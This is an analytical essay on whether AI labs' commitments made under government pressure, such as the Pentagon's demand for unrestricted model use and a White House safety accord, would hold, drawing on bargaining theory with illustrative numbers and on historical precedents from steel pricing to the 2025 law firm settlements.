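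David Owens, in "Duress, Deception, and the Validity of a Promise" (2007), argues that duress cancels a promise when the recipient has wronged the person making it. Under this test, it matters to whom the companies made their promises, a question that the debate over the Accord has mostly ignored. If they promised President Trump, and he had obtained the signatures by an improper threat, they could reasonably say that they owed him nothing. But they wrote that the controls would give confidence to their customers and the public, who threatened nobody. If the promises were made to those people, a threat from Trump would not cancel them, just as a man who promises a taxi driver double the fare while fleeing a robber still owes the driver the money.

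The companies' claim that they acted under duress is weak. They faced bad publicity, possible regulation and unfriendly voters, which are ordinary conditions for a large business whose products have just caused harm. Several of them had called for stronger safety measures before the meeting. They also promised things that a careful developer arguably ought to do without being asked, and being threatened would not release them from duties they already had.

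A lab that accepted an all-lawful-uses term because officials threatened to blacklist it made its promise to the body that threatened it. The threat may have been illegal, and the promise removed a protection for other people. These differences from the Accord make the moral case for breaking the promise much stronger than the case for abandoning the Accord, although a court is far more likely to enforce the contract than the Accord.

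If the companies made their promise to the public, the president also cannot release them from it. A later White House could announce that the Accord no longer matters, which would free the company that had shut out its auditor from political pressure. But the company would still owe an explanation to the customers it had told to expect an audit.

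## Whether the deal holds once the pressure changes

Courts can enforce few of these deals, so most will last only while both sides prefer keeping them to breaking them. That preference depends on what each side would face without the deal, which a new president or a rival's new model can change quickly. Economists and military strategists have studied bargaining of this kind since the 1950s, mostly with wars and wage disputes in mind.

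### How a threat changes the terms

In "Two-Person Cooperative Games" (1953), the mathematician John Nash analysed bargaining between two sides that can each threaten harm if talks fail. If the two can divide money freely, his solution gives each side what it would get if talks failed, called its threat point, plus half of what they jointly gain by agreeing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a deal between a lab and the Pentagon would create $1 billion of value, which they would split equally, and that both get nothing if talks fail. Now suppose the Pentagon can answer a refusal with a blacklist that would cost the lab $1.7 billion and cost the Pentagon $0.3 billion, because it would have to replace the lab's model. A deal now creates $1 billion and avoids $2 billion of losses. If they split that $3 billion gain equally, each ends up $1.5 billion better off than if talks failed. That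 leaves the Pentagon $1.2 billion ahead and the lab $0.2 billion worse off than if the two had never dealt with each other. The lab still signs, because refusing would cost it $1.7 billion.

Nash assumed that each side had to carry out its threat if talks failed. Officials may prefer not to, because punishing a company usually hurts them too. *Extortion and trade negotiations* counts a move as a threat only if the person making it would be worse off carrying it out than if he had done nothing.

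*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), the text of a 1959 lecture, describes this as a problem that almost every blackmailer faces. In Ellsberg's game, the victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept the result or punish the victim. Ellsberg listed four ways to make the punishment believable. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, stake something he forfeits if he backs down, leave the victim unsure what a rational person would do, or appear irrational.

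The economist Thomas Schelling had explored the first two methods in "An Essay on Bargaining" (1956). In one example, a house buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000 for the house. He can then truthfully say that he won't go higher, and a seller who would rather accept $16,000 than lose the sale has to take it. But if the seller has made a similar bet about his own minimum price, there may be no sale.

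Both sides in the February dispute had limited their own freedom in this way. Hegseth had ordered officials in January to put the all-lawful-uses term in every AI contract, so an exception for Anthropic would have been a retreat from his own policy. Amodei then refused in public on grounds of conscience, which made it embarrassing for him to sign a day later.

Officials may also punish one company's refusal to comply as a way to influence other companies. *Factors of extortion scenarios* distinguishes one-off confrontations from those in which a threat also sends a signal to others. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California thought the government had made a public example of Anthropic, presumably for other AI companies and defence contractors to see. That would explain why the Pentagon carried out its threat even though doing so disrupted its own systems.

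### The price at which a lab gives in

Take a lab that would lose a $0.2 billion contract and $3 billion of other business if the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. These numbers are also invented. The lab thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a court would undo the designation and save the other business. Its expected loss from punishment, X, is therefore:

X = 0.2 + (0.5 × 3) = $1.7 billion

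The lab has to count the contract in full because, as Anthropic found, winning in court does not make the Pentagon keep buying.

If the lab thinks it has an 80% chance of being punished for refusing, the expected cost of refusing is 0.8 × $1.7 billion, or $1.36 billion. It gives in if keeping the limit is worth less to it than that.

Ellsberg asked how much risk the victim would run before complying. A lab that values its limit at $1 billion will refuse as long as it puts the chance of punishment below 1 ÷ 1.7, or about 59 percent. Such estimates are subjective, as Ellsberg stressed, so two boards with the same accounts and lawyers could reasonably decide differently.

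The result also depends heavily on the courts. If the lab's chance of undoing the designation rises to 80 percent, X falls to $0.8 billion, and the lab gives up only limits worth less than $0.64 billion. If the chance falls to 20 percent, X rises to $2.6 billion and that threshold rises to $2.08 billion. Anthropic's lawsuits therefore affect what other labs will concede, even though the rulings don't cover them. Lin's ruling lowered the estimated loss from refusing, and the D.C. Circuit's raised it, though the exclusion it upheld is much narrower than the full set of measures. If the full court takes the case, as Morse expects, the estimate could change again.

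### Whether giving in ends the danger

The $1.36 billion threshold assumes that a lab is safe once it gives in. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that officials would punish it anyway. Giving in now costs the lab its limit plus 0.3 × $1.7 billion, or $0.51 billion, and the threshold falls to $0.85 billion. The general rule is that a lab gives in if:

value of the limit < (chance of punishment after refusing − chance of punishment after giving in) × X

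A lab that values its limit at $1 billion would have given in when signing made it safe, but it refuses now that signing no longer does, even though the threat is just as large and as likely as before. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, quotes Schelling's 1966 statement that "the object of a threat is to give somebody a choice." If the lab expects to suffer whatever it does, officials gain nothing by making punishment more certain.

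If Lin was right that signing would not have averted the sanctions, Anthropic was equally likely to face them whether or not it signed, so it had no financial reason to give up a limit it valued even slightly.

But she inferred this from what the government's lawyers argued months later. Hegseth had offered signing as the way to avoid punishment, and the Pentagon did not designate OpenAI after it signed. The chance of punishment after signing was probably well below 0.8, but it was not zero. Trump announced his government-wide ban more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline, so a company that planned to sign at the last minute would have been banned first.

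Cebul and colleagues argue that power makes threats more believable and promises of restraint less so. They tested this by asking Americans how they would respond to demands from China in an imaginary crisis. When China was more powerful, participants believed its threats more and its assurances less, but a record of past restraint made the assurances more convincing. Members of the public imagining a crisis are a poor substitute for a company's directors, but directors face the same problem when a customer that can hurt them again next year promises restraint.

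Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, reports that US threats against other states have succeeded only 18 to 31 percent of the time, depending on how researchers count. Those rates come from disputes between governments, so they don't show how often threats against a lab would succeed. His reasons why targets fear punishment even after complying are more relevant to labs. Officials may attach several demands to one punishment, so that meeting one of them brings no relief. Michael's memo complained about Anthropic's contract terms, its conduct in the press and its questions about a military operation, and signing would have settled only the contract terms. A target may also face several people who can punish it independently, as Anthropic faced both Hegseth and the president. And a concession may invite another threat by revealing, for example, how much pressure the company can take.

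A government can make its assurances more believable by letting someone else judge whether it keeps them. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) models leaders who need supporters to win power but are tempted not to pay them afterwards. A leader whom nobody can judge attracts little support, so he does better by organising his supporters into a court that could bring him down. By the same logic, a lab would have more reason to sign if a judge could hold the Pentagon to a promise not to designate it. Judges who defer heavily to the Pentagon make its threats stronger, but they also give the lab less reason to trust its assurances.

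Even if a lab signed under threat, the Pentagon would face some of the uncertainty about suppliers that Thayer describes, because the company would still object to some lawful uses of its model. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling described a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will identify him. Both men would want the prisoner to be able to bind himself to silence.

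Duress law is designed to make it hard for a party under pressure to give a binding promise. If a lab can later cancel an agreement it signed, the Pentagon has less reason to rely on it. Officials who see this will ask for something the lab can't take back, such as a working copy of the model on the Pentagon's own systems.

### The next demand

In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded territory from Finland, a far weaker country, and offered other land in exchange. Finland refused, fought, and lost more territory than the Soviets had first demanded. Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, uses this crisis to explain why weak states often defy strong ones. A state that gives in gets a reputation for it, which may attract further demands. A strong state could make up for this by asking for less or offering something in return, but Sechser argues that strong states tend to underestimate how much weak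 states care about their reputations.

Hegseth may have misjudged what the dispute meant for Anthropic. To the Pentagon, it was about two clauses that other suppliers had not insisted on. Anthropic also had to consider what its staff, its customers and later defence secretaries would conclude if it gave in to a three-day deadline. Nobody has reported that the Pentagon offered Anthropic anything beyond the contract itself in exchange for giving up the two clauses.

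Cebul and colleagues propose a simpler explanation for defiance, which is that the target expects intolerable demands whatever it does, so it may as well keep what it has. A company could refuse in private if it simply expected more demands, but it would need to refuse in public to build a reputation for toughness. Anthropic refused in public, which fits Sechser's account better, but it may also have been trying to win support in Congress or reassure its staff.

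The prospect of another demand lowers the lab's threshold further. Suppose that giving in creates a 50 percent chance that officials will demand that the lab give up a second limit, worth $0.6 billion to the lab, and that the lab would comply. This adds $0.3 billion to the expected cost of giving in, so the threshold falls from $0.85 billion to $0.55 billion.

Officials told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to remove all of its restrictions. Anthropic had dropped most of them before the ultimatum, but the Pentagon was still insisting on its original demand. That is less alarming for other labs than if the Pentagon had asked for more after each concession.

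Resisting every demand is not always sensible either, because a lab has limited money and goodwill. It may do better to concede a less important restriction and save those resources to defend a more important one. Anthropic's concessions on foreign intelligence and cyber operations look like this kind of choice.

A threat also loses force once officials have carried it out. "Pain sheds its coercive power when it cannot be avoided," Pauly writes. After 27 February, Anthropic had less to fear from another refusal. But officials can still bargain with a punishment they can lift. The Pentagon could offer to end the Section 4713 exclusion in return for the all-lawful-uses term, and that offer will become more attractive if Anthropic loses more business because of the exclusion.

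### Who gains power after signing

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described what scholars now call the obsolescing bargain. A mining company can get good terms from a foreign government before it invests, because the government wants the mine and the company can go elsewhere. Once the company has dug the mine, it can't take the mine elsewhere. The government then raises taxes or rewrites the contract, and the company usually stays because leaving would cost even more.

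A lab that supplies the Pentagon makes similar investments when it trains special versions of its models, obtains security clearances for its staff and adapts its product to classified networks. Much of that spending has no other use. Delivering a model weakens the lab's position further, because a model already running on the Pentagon's systems may keep working even if relations break down. Anthropic, for example, could not switch off or alter the Claude models it had delivered.

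However, a language model may be outdated within a year, while a mine can stay valuable for decades. According to the evidence before Lin, Anthropic couldn't update a deployed Claude model like ordinary software and had to supply a new one. A lab with a better model therefore regains bargaining power at each release. Seven weeks after the president banned Anthropic's products, White House officials were discussing possible collaboration with the company on its new Mythos model.

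The Pentagon also becomes dependent on a lab as it builds the lab's model into its systems, and it may press for better terms before that dependence grows. So who gains after signing depends on whether the Pentagon can replace the model faster than the lab can replace the contract's revenue. Anthropic and the Pentagon were closely matched in 2026. The Pentagon took about seven months to remove Claude, and Anthropic survived the loss of the contract.

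### When rivals accept

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the Pentagon. Each lab that accepts an all-lawful-uses term makes it cheaper for the Pentagon to punish one that refuses. In the Nash example, carrying out the threat would have cost the Pentagon $0.3 billion, because it would have had to replace the lab's model. If a rival can supply an equally good model at no extra cost, the lab's loss grows from $0.2 billion to $0.35 billion.

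A ready replacement also makes punishment more likely. If the chance that the Pentagon carries out its threat rises from 0.8 to 0.95, and the chance of punishment after signing stays at 0.3, the threshold rises from $0.85 billion to about $1.1 billion. A lab that values its limit at $1 billion would now give it up.

If a rival's model will do the surveillance anyway, a lab's refusal protects fewer people, and a board that cares mainly about consequences may decide that the limit is no longer worth keeping. But the limit could also become more valuable commercially, because the lab can present itself to customers and recruits as the company that refused.

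The labs would be in a stronger position if they all refused the term, but any one of them could then win the Pentagon's business by accepting it. An agreement among competitors to reject the term might also raise antitrust problems. Some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit supporting Anthropic, their employers' rival.

Rivals do help a lab in one respect, because a government with several good suppliers has less reason to use the Defense Production Act to compel one of them. A lab with a unique model could bargain for better terms, but the government would also have the most reason to compel it.

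When the pressure is for more safety, a lab can keep a commitment more easily if its rivals have accepted it too. A lab that is the only one paying for outside audits may lose business to competitors that release models faster. If all six signatories of the Accord carry out their audits, each loses less business, but if one stops, continuing becomes more expensive for the others.

### Keeping a safety pledge after signing

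Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a threat has to be carried out only if it fails to change the other side's behavior, whereas a promise has to be kept if it succeeds. So if a government threatens a lab and gets a promise of safety work, the government doesn't have to act on its threat, but the lab has to fund the work every year, including years when nobody is paying attention.

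Suppose, again with invented numbers, that keeping a pledge costs a lab $0.3 billion a year and breaking it would cost $1 billion if someone enforced it. If the chance of enforcement is 50 percent, breaking the pledge costs $0.5 billion on average, so the lab keeps it, but if the chance falls to 20 percent, the average cost drops to $0.2 billion and the lab saves money by breaking it. The pledge holds as long as the lab thinks the chance of enforcement is above 30 percent.

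The $1 billion cannot come mainly from fines, since California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. Most of it would have to come from customers leaving, investors suing or agencies cancelling contracts. A lab that expected only a fine would save money by breaking this pledge, even if it knew it would be caught.

A change of administration could move the chance of enforcement across the 30 percent mark. The White House is now setting dates for the Accord's signatories, but President Trump's term ends in January 2029 and his successor may have no interest in the Accord. Suppose there is a 37.5 percent chance that the White House would act on a breach and a 20 percent chance each for California and New York, independently of one another.

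| Who might act on a breach | Chance that at least one acts | Expected cost of a breach | Does the lab keep the pledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House and California | 50% | $0.5 billion | Yes |
| California only | 20% | $0.2 billion | No |
| California and New York | 36% | $0.36 billion | Yes |

Two weak enforcers can therefore replace a stronger one that has lost interest. The 36 percent figure is probably too high, because the two states would hear about the same breaches and might miss the same ones. A federal law that overrode both states would remove both enforcers at once.

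The cost of keeping the pledge can also change. A lab that has already built its monitoring system and hired its safety team may have to spend only $0.1 billion a year to continue. It would then keep the pledge at any chance of enforcement above 10 percent, including in the 20 percent case. The risk that a lab breaks its pledge is greatest when keeping it becomes more expensive over time, for example if an audit would delay a model that a rival is about to match.

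An all-lawful-uses term should be easier to keep in place than a safety pledge because the lab can honour it without extra work each year. If the lab breaks the term by restricting the model, the customer will probably notice at once. Pressure to drop limits may therefore have longer-lasting effects than pressure to adopt them, even after the officials who applied it have left.

Such a term can still be reversed when the contract ends. Suppose that under a new administration the probability of punishment falls to 0.2 if the lab refuses the term and 0.1 if it accepts. With X still at $1.7 billion, the lab would now accept only if the limit it gave up were worth less than $0.17 billion. A lab that had given up a limit worth $1 billion would want it back, but might not get it. A new defence secretary who would never blacklist a company may still want an unrestricted model, and rivals may still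 be offering one.

### What the numbers leave out

A single price for a limit does not show who would object to losing it. Researchers who object can leave for a competitor, and the lab may not know how many will until it has signed. If their leaving would cost the lab $0.4 billion, and the board has not already included that loss in the limit's value, the threshold falls by the same amount.

Public support can offset part of the punishment for refusing. When the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the exclusion in April, it noted evidence that Anthropic had gained financially from refusing. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reproduces the passage, which quotes Amodei telling employees that the public and the media "see us as the heroes" and that the company was second in the app store. App downloads may not replace defence revenue, and public enthusiasm may fade before the exclusion ends. But a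 board that expected this reaction would have had another reason to refuse.

It is harder to estimate how much pressure would overcome a company's convictions. Anthropic said that dropping its limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". *Coercion, Survival, and War* observes that coercion between states sometimes fails because the demands are too severe to concede. A company may find a demand that contradicts its reason for existing just as severe, and no realistic threat would then make it sign. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) considers it unclear whether Anthropic refused out of real commitment, for commercial positioning or to reach a compromise. The motive matters because a company that refused for commercial reasons will reconsider when the market changes, while one that refused from conviction will reconsider only if its leaders change their minds or leave.

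The calculations also treat the government as one person with one plan. Lin saw it following two courses in early 2026: Michael was trading contract drafts with Amodei while Hegseth threatened and then punished Anthropic. She thought officials might well have made a quiet deal with the company after punishing it in public. A lab in that position has to estimate whether the official offering the deal can stop his colleagues from punishing it. If he can't, the lab should raise its estimate of the chance of punishment after signing, even if he is sincere.

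## What became of earlier deals made under state pressure

Governments have pressed large companies into concessions before, and in most cases enough time has passed to see how long the concessions lasted. Six disputes, from the 1962 dispute over steel prices to the law firms' settlements with President Trump in 2025, provide a rough check on the bargaining models, which use invented numbers. None of these companies sold anything much like a language model, so comparisons with AI labs need some adjustment.

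### The steel price of 1962

On 10 April 1962 Roger Blough, the chairman of U.S. Steel, went to the White House and handed President Kennedy a press release announcing that the company would raise its prices by $6 a ton, or about 3.5 percent, from midnight. Kennedy was furious, because his officials had just persuaded the steelworkers' union to accept a modest contract and he had expected prices to hold in return. But U.S. Steel had never promised to hold them, and Kennedy acknowledged at a press conference the next day that the government had not asked either side for an assurance.

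Several other large producers matched the increase, and Kennedy accused them of "irresponsible defiance of the public interest". No statute let him set steel prices, so his officials used other powers. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation, and FBI agents woke reporters before dawn to check a remark by the president of Bethlehem Steel. The Pentagon told its contractors to buy from companies that had not raised their prices, and it ordered submarine plate from one of them, Lukens Steel. Hegseth's order to contractors went much further, since it covered their private dealings as well as their defence work.

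U.S. Steel withdrew the increase on 13 April, about 72 hours after announcing it. By then Inland Steel and Kaiser Steel had decided to keep their old prices, and Bethlehem had withdrawn its own increase. A company charging $6 more than its rivals for nearly identical steel would have lost orders whatever the president did, so the government's threats may have mattered less than Inland's decision. Language models are less interchangeable than steel, so a lab with a better model has somewhat more room to hold out alone.

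The withdrawal covered only one price rise and had no end date. In April 1963 Wheeling Steel raised the prices of selected products, and other producers, including U.S. Steel, followed. Kennedy warned against a general increase but called selective changes "characteristic of any healthy private economy". The companies raised selected prices again that autumn.

The rollback held for about a year. The steel companies broke no promise when they raised prices again, because Kennedy had only gotten them to cancel one increase. They made the later increases in a way he was willing to tolerate.

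### The bank rescue of 2008

On 13 October 2008, during the financial crisis, the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, called in the heads of nine large banks and told them to sell the government $125 billion of new shares. He wanted all nine to take part so that accepting the money would not make any of them look weak. The Treasury's talking points, which the campaign group Judicial Watch later obtained, included a warning that if a bank found the offer unappealing, its regulator would require it to take the money "in any circumstance".

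Richard Kovacevich, the chairman of Wells Fargo, objected. Paulson recalls in his memoir *On the Brink* (2010) that he replied that the regulator, who was in the room, would find the bank short of capital, and that the bank could not then raise money privately. Wells Fargo and the others agreed that day.

Each bank signed a detailed contract that gave the Treasury a 5 percent dividend, rising to 9 percent after five years, and limited the bank's own dividends, share buybacks and executive pay. One clause allowed the Treasury to amend the contract by itself if Congress changed the relevant statutes. Four months later Congress tightened the pay limits, restricting bonuses for top staff at the largest recipients to a third of their total pay, and the banks had no right to object.

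The same law made it easier for banks to leave the program. For the first three years, the contracts had allowed a bank to repay only with money it raised by selling new shares. Congress removed that condition, though the Treasury still had to consult the bank's regulator. In June 2009 ten banks, including five of the original nine, repaid about $68 billion. Bank of America and Wells Fargo followed in December, and the Treasury sold its last ordinary shares in Citigroup a year later. Each bank's pay limits ended when it repaid.

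The contracts also recorded that the banks would expand lending, but only in an introductory passage and without a figure. Economists still disagree about whether the banks did so. Duchin and Sosyura, in "Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios" (2014), found that banks that received aid moved towards riskier loans without clearly lending more. Li, in "TARP Funds Distribution and Bank Loan Supply" (2013), found that the aid increased lending at banks that had been short of capital.

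A lab is less exposed than the banks were in one way, because no regulator can scare off its investors overnight by declaring it short of capital. But its deal is harder to undo. The banks ended their conditions by returning the money, while a lab that has delivered an unrestricted model cannot restore limits on its use by refunding the fee.

### Yahoo and Apple

Yahoo and Apple both went to court against government demands, but only Apple could do so in public and without first obeying.

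The Protect America Act, which Congress passed in August 2007, let the government order communications companies to help it monitor people it believed to be abroad, without a warrant for each person. Yahoo refused the orders it received that autumn, arguing that they violated its customers' Fourth Amendment rights. In April 2008 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, ordered Yahoo to comply. Yahoo appealed, but the judges would not suspend the order during the appeal, and the government asked for a fine of at least $250,000 for each day of delay. Yahoo began complying in May.

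The appeals court ruled against Yahoo in August 2008 (*In re Directives*). It accepted that Yahoo could argue on behalf of its customers, because the statute gave companies a right to challenge the orders, but held that the surveillance was reasonable. The court released a version of its opinion the following January with Yahoo's name removed, and the public learned only in 2013 which company had fought the case.

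The pressure on Yahoo never eased, because Congress replaced the temporary Protect America Act with a similar power in July 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, under three different presidents. Yahoo was bound by law, so it had no promise to take back when a new president took office. Congress has passed no comparable law requiring AI labs to provide their models for surveillance, though officials might try to use the Defense Production Act that way.

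Apple's dispute with the FBI began after a couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. The FBI had an iPhone used by one of the attackers but could not safely guess its passcode, because the phone might erase its data after ten wrong attempts. On 16 February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove this protection. She relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders they need to do their work. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, refused in an open letter, and the company asked the judge to cancel the order.

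No court decided whether the order was lawful. The day before the hearing in March, the government asked for a delay because an outside party had offered another way into the phone. A week later it said it had the data and no longer needed Apple. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general found that an FBI technical unit hadn't turned to an outside supplier until the eve of the court application, and that the supplier had by then done most of the work on a way in.

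Apple kept its limit and later made its phones harder to open, but the government still read the phone. The only ruling Apple won that would protect it next time was a Brooklyn judge's refusal of a similar request in a drug case. A lab could likewise keep a usage restriction and the Pentagon could buy from a rival.

The government needed Apple's engineers because the protection was built into the phone, whereas Anthropic's two limits had no such technical protection. Apple also sold mostly to consumers, and nobody in the government tried to stop contractors from buying iPhones.

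### Google in China

In January 2006 Google launched google.cn, a local version of its site that left out results the Chinese authorities objected to. It accepted this censorship to get reliable access to the Chinese market. Until then it had served Chinese users from abroad. Elliot Schrage, a Google vice president, told a House hearing that February that Google's main site had been unreachable in China about 10 percent of the time and that Google News was never available. Google needed a licence to operate inside the country, and licensed companies had to follow the censorship rules.

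Google set some limits of its own. It told users when it had removed search results, and it kept its email and blogging services out of China so that officials could not demand users' data from local staff.

The arrangement lasted four years. On 12 January 2010 Google's chief legal officer, David Drummond, announced that hackers in China had attacked the company and tried to get into the Gmail accounts of human rights activists. He also cited growing restrictions on online speech and said Google was no longer willing to censor its results. On 22 March Google began redirecting google.cn visitors to an uncensored site in Hong Kong.

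The Chinese government had not relaxed its demands. Google left because the drawbacks of staying had grown, and it could afford to leave because China provided only a small part of its revenue. An American lab can likewise give up the Pentagon's business, but to escape US law it would have to move the whole company, and even that might not be enough.

After Google began redirecting its Chinese search users to its Hong Kong site, China's filters still blocked sensitive results. In July 2010 Google replaced the automatic redirect with a page where users had to click through to the Hong Kong site, and China renewed its licence. In 2018 The Intercept reported that Google was building a censored search app for China. Staff protested, and a Google executive told the Senate in July 2019 that the company had ended the project. Google's later managers had been willing to reconsider a decision that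 their predecessors had announced as a matter of principle.

### The law firms of 2025

In the closest precedent, Trump used some of the same methods against law firms associated with his political opponents. He signed executive orders in March and April 2025 that aimed to remove lawyers' security clearances, restrict their access to federal buildings and cancel the firms' government contracts, according to States United's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders* reports that the orders also required government contractors to disclose whether they had hired the firms. A firm with large corporate clients therefore risked losing business far beyond its dealings with the government, as Anthropic did a year later.

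Nine firms settled. Paul Weiss did so within a week of an order against it, and the other eight before Trump had issued one against them. They promised free legal work worth $940 million in total:

| Firm | Pledge |
|---|---|
| Paul Weiss | $40 million |
| Cadwalader, Milbank, Skadden, Willkie Farr | $100 million each |
| A&O Shearman, Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins, Simpson Thacher | $125 million each |

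Much of what the law firms agreed to was never written down in an enforceable form. Kirkland told Congress that the only written statement of its deal's terms was Trump's social media post of April 2025, according to Raw Story's *'Implicit or overt threats'* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report. A letter from lawmakers, reproduced by Capitol Releases, quotes Paul Weiss's description of its pledge as four years of free work to help veterans, combat antisemitism and promote fairness in the justice system.

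The two sides also disagree about who chooses the work. Trump has suggested that he could assign the firms to matters such as tariffs and coal leasing. A&O Shearman wrote that its agreement does not "call for, or permit" the administration to choose its clients or cases, according to AlterNet's *'Complete independence'*.

#### What the firms have delivered

In November 2026 Kirkland became the first of the nine firms to give Congress figures. It had done 6,491 hours of free work for federal bodies, which it valued at $11.8 million. About $4 million of that was for the Commerce Department and $2.2 million for the Pentagon, according to ABA Journal's *Kirkland provided $11.8M in free legal work for Trump administration* (2026). In *Big Law sold out to save itself*, Elias cites a further $18.7 million of work for outside clients in the causes that Trump's post listed. Elias is a Democratic lawyer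 and a critic of the deals, but his figure comes from the news channel MS NOW, which attributes it to Kirkland.

The two figures add up to $30.5 million, or about a quarter of the pledge after 19 months. At an even pace over four years, the period Paul Weiss mentioned, Kirkland would have reached about 40 percent by then. The total is also a poor measure of how much the threat achieved, because Kirkland told Congress it would have considered such work without any agreement.

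The firm values its work at about $1,800 an hour. At that rate, $125 million buys roughly 69,000 hours, and fewer each time the firm raises its fees. The other eight firms have published no comparable figures, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $940 million they have delivered.

Kirkland has also refused requests to work on the census, the renaming of the Kennedy Center and a Postal Service plan for mail ballots, and to represent a veterans' group that supported Trump's planned arch in Washington. No public evidence shows that the administration punished the firm for refusing.

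#### Further demands

The administration kept making requests after the settlements. Weeks later, Trump signed an order on policing that called for "private-sector pro bono assistance" for officers. According to a letter from the office of Rep. Min, a California Democrat, press reports took this to mean help from the nine firms. Several firms also reportedly did free work for the Commerce Department on trade deals, which is hard to fit into a pledge about veterans and antisemitism.

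That work may itself be unlawful. The Antideficiency Act limits the free services that federal agencies can accept, and the law professor Zachary Price told the New York Times that the arrangement violated the spirit of the act. Kirkland replied that the act does not cover services that both sides agree will be free, and that it governs officials rather than law firms.

Shareholders are suing the chipmaker Intel for handing the government a stake of almost 10 percent, and they allege that the promises Skadden made to the president in its deal gave the firm a conflict of interest when it advised Intel's board. *Schiff, Blumenthal & Raskin Demand Answers from Big Law Firm* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, quotes their complaint at length. These are allegations, but a lab that gave in to officials could face similar doubts from customers about whose interests it serves.

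In July 2026 the Justice Department sent subpoenas to 14 law firms, including those that had settled. The department asked for their communications with Boris Epshteyn, the president's personal lawyer, who had negotiated the deals, and ordered their leaders to give evidence in August, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *DOJ Subpoenas 14 Law Firms Over Trump Executive Orders and Deals*. The subpoenas arose from the American Bar Association's lawsuit challenging the campaign against law firms. Techdirt's *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals* (2026) quotes the New York Times as reporting that some of the firms feared a new executive order if they resisted.

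That fear is why a pledge with almost no legal content can last. A court would struggle to enforce a social media post, but the president can issue another order at any time. Settling may still have been good business. The legal writer David Lat has argued that these firms did not fare badly, and Techdirt concedes this even though it strongly disapproves of the deals. Lat also found that large firms were mostly absent from the lawsuits against the administration's policies. If so, the firms have avoided such cases, which they never publicly promised to do, more reliably than they have delivered the free work they pledged.

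#### The firms that sued

The law firms Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey refused to settle, and each won in district court by the end of June 2025. In *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Howell (2025) permanently blocked the order against the firm and wrote that no president had ever issued one like it.

The government appealed, told the D.C. Circuit on 2 March 2026 that it would drop the appeals, then changed its mind and got permission to continue. The panel that heard the case in May includes Judge Rao, who joined the ruling against Anthropic in September, and two judges appointed by President Obama. James Pearce, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders*, thought the government's best chance was to save the part of the orders that revoked security clearances. The court was expected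 to rule within weeks but had not ruled by late July.

The four court wins did not help the firms that had already settled. Kirkland made its deal in April 2025, and the first ruling came three weeks later, so the firm must have done most of its free work after a judge had found this kind of threat unconstitutional.

A law firm that regrets its deal still has some control. It can work slowly, refuse particular cases and count work it would have done anyway toward the deal. A lab that hands over a model under a term allowing all lawful uses gives up most of that control.

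### The cases compared

| Case | Threat | Concession and its legal form | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Steel, 1962 | Antitrust investigation, lost defence orders | Withdrew one price rise, with no written promise | Raised selected prices about a year later |
| Nine banks, 2008 | A finding by regulators that they needed capital | Sold shares under detailed contracts | Five repaid within nine months, and the conditions ended |
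| Yahoo, 2007–08 | Fines of at least $250,000 a day | Obeyed orders under a statute | Lost its appeal, and Congress kept the power |
| Apple, 2016 | A court order to write software | None | The government withdrew |
| Google, 2006–10 | Unreliable access to China, no licence | Censored its results as a condition of its licence | Stopped after four years |
| Nine law firms, 2025 | Executive orders | Pledged $940 million of free work, mostly without published contracts | Still partly delivering, with the scope in dispute |
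| Four law firms, 2025 | Executive orders | None | Won in district court, with the appeal undecided in late July 2026 |

A detailed contract did not make a concession last longer. The banks signed the most precise terms of any party in the table, and five banks were free of them in about eight months. The law firms' vague pledges have already lasted more than twice as long. Because the terms specified exactly what the banks owed, the banks knew exactly what they had to do to end their obligations.

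Dependence on the government explains the timing better. The banks left once investors would fund them again, and Google left a market it could do without. Yahoo could not operate in the United States without obeying US courts. The law firms' clients will need federal approvals for as long as Trump is president, and he loses nothing by threatening the firms again. On this evidence, a lab's concession to the Pentagon would last until the lab no longer needed federal business or until officials stopped caring about the concession.

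Monitoring also matters. The bank contracts give the clearest evidence because the same companies made two kinds of promise on the same day, under the same pressure. Officials could check the limits on pay, and banks disliked those limits so much that they had a reason to repay early. The promise to lend more set no amount, and economists still disagree about whether the banks kept it. The law firms' pledges resemble the lending promise, since the public had to wait 19 months for one firm to count its own hours. The Accord's promise of an outside audit also resembles it.

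Courts helped only companies that had not yet given in. Apple and the four law firms could argue in public before they had lost much, while Yahoo had to comply before its appeal was over. The banks had an afternoon to decide, and U.S. Steel received no formal order that a judge could have reviewed. None of the companies that made concessions later asked a court to cancel them for duress, including the law firms among them, which had the expertise to do so.

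Giving in often led to wider demands. Congress tightened the banks' pay limits after they had signed, Google faced growing restrictions on online speech, and the law firms received requests well outside the causes they had agreed to support. The steel companies were the exception. After they rolled back their prices, Kennedy tried to repair his relations with business, and when they tried raising prices again a year later, he let them.

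### What the record leaves out

People know about most of these disputes because a company fought in public or because someone later released the files. A company that quietly does what an official asks leaves almost no public record. If Yahoo had complied at once, there would have been no appeal file to release.

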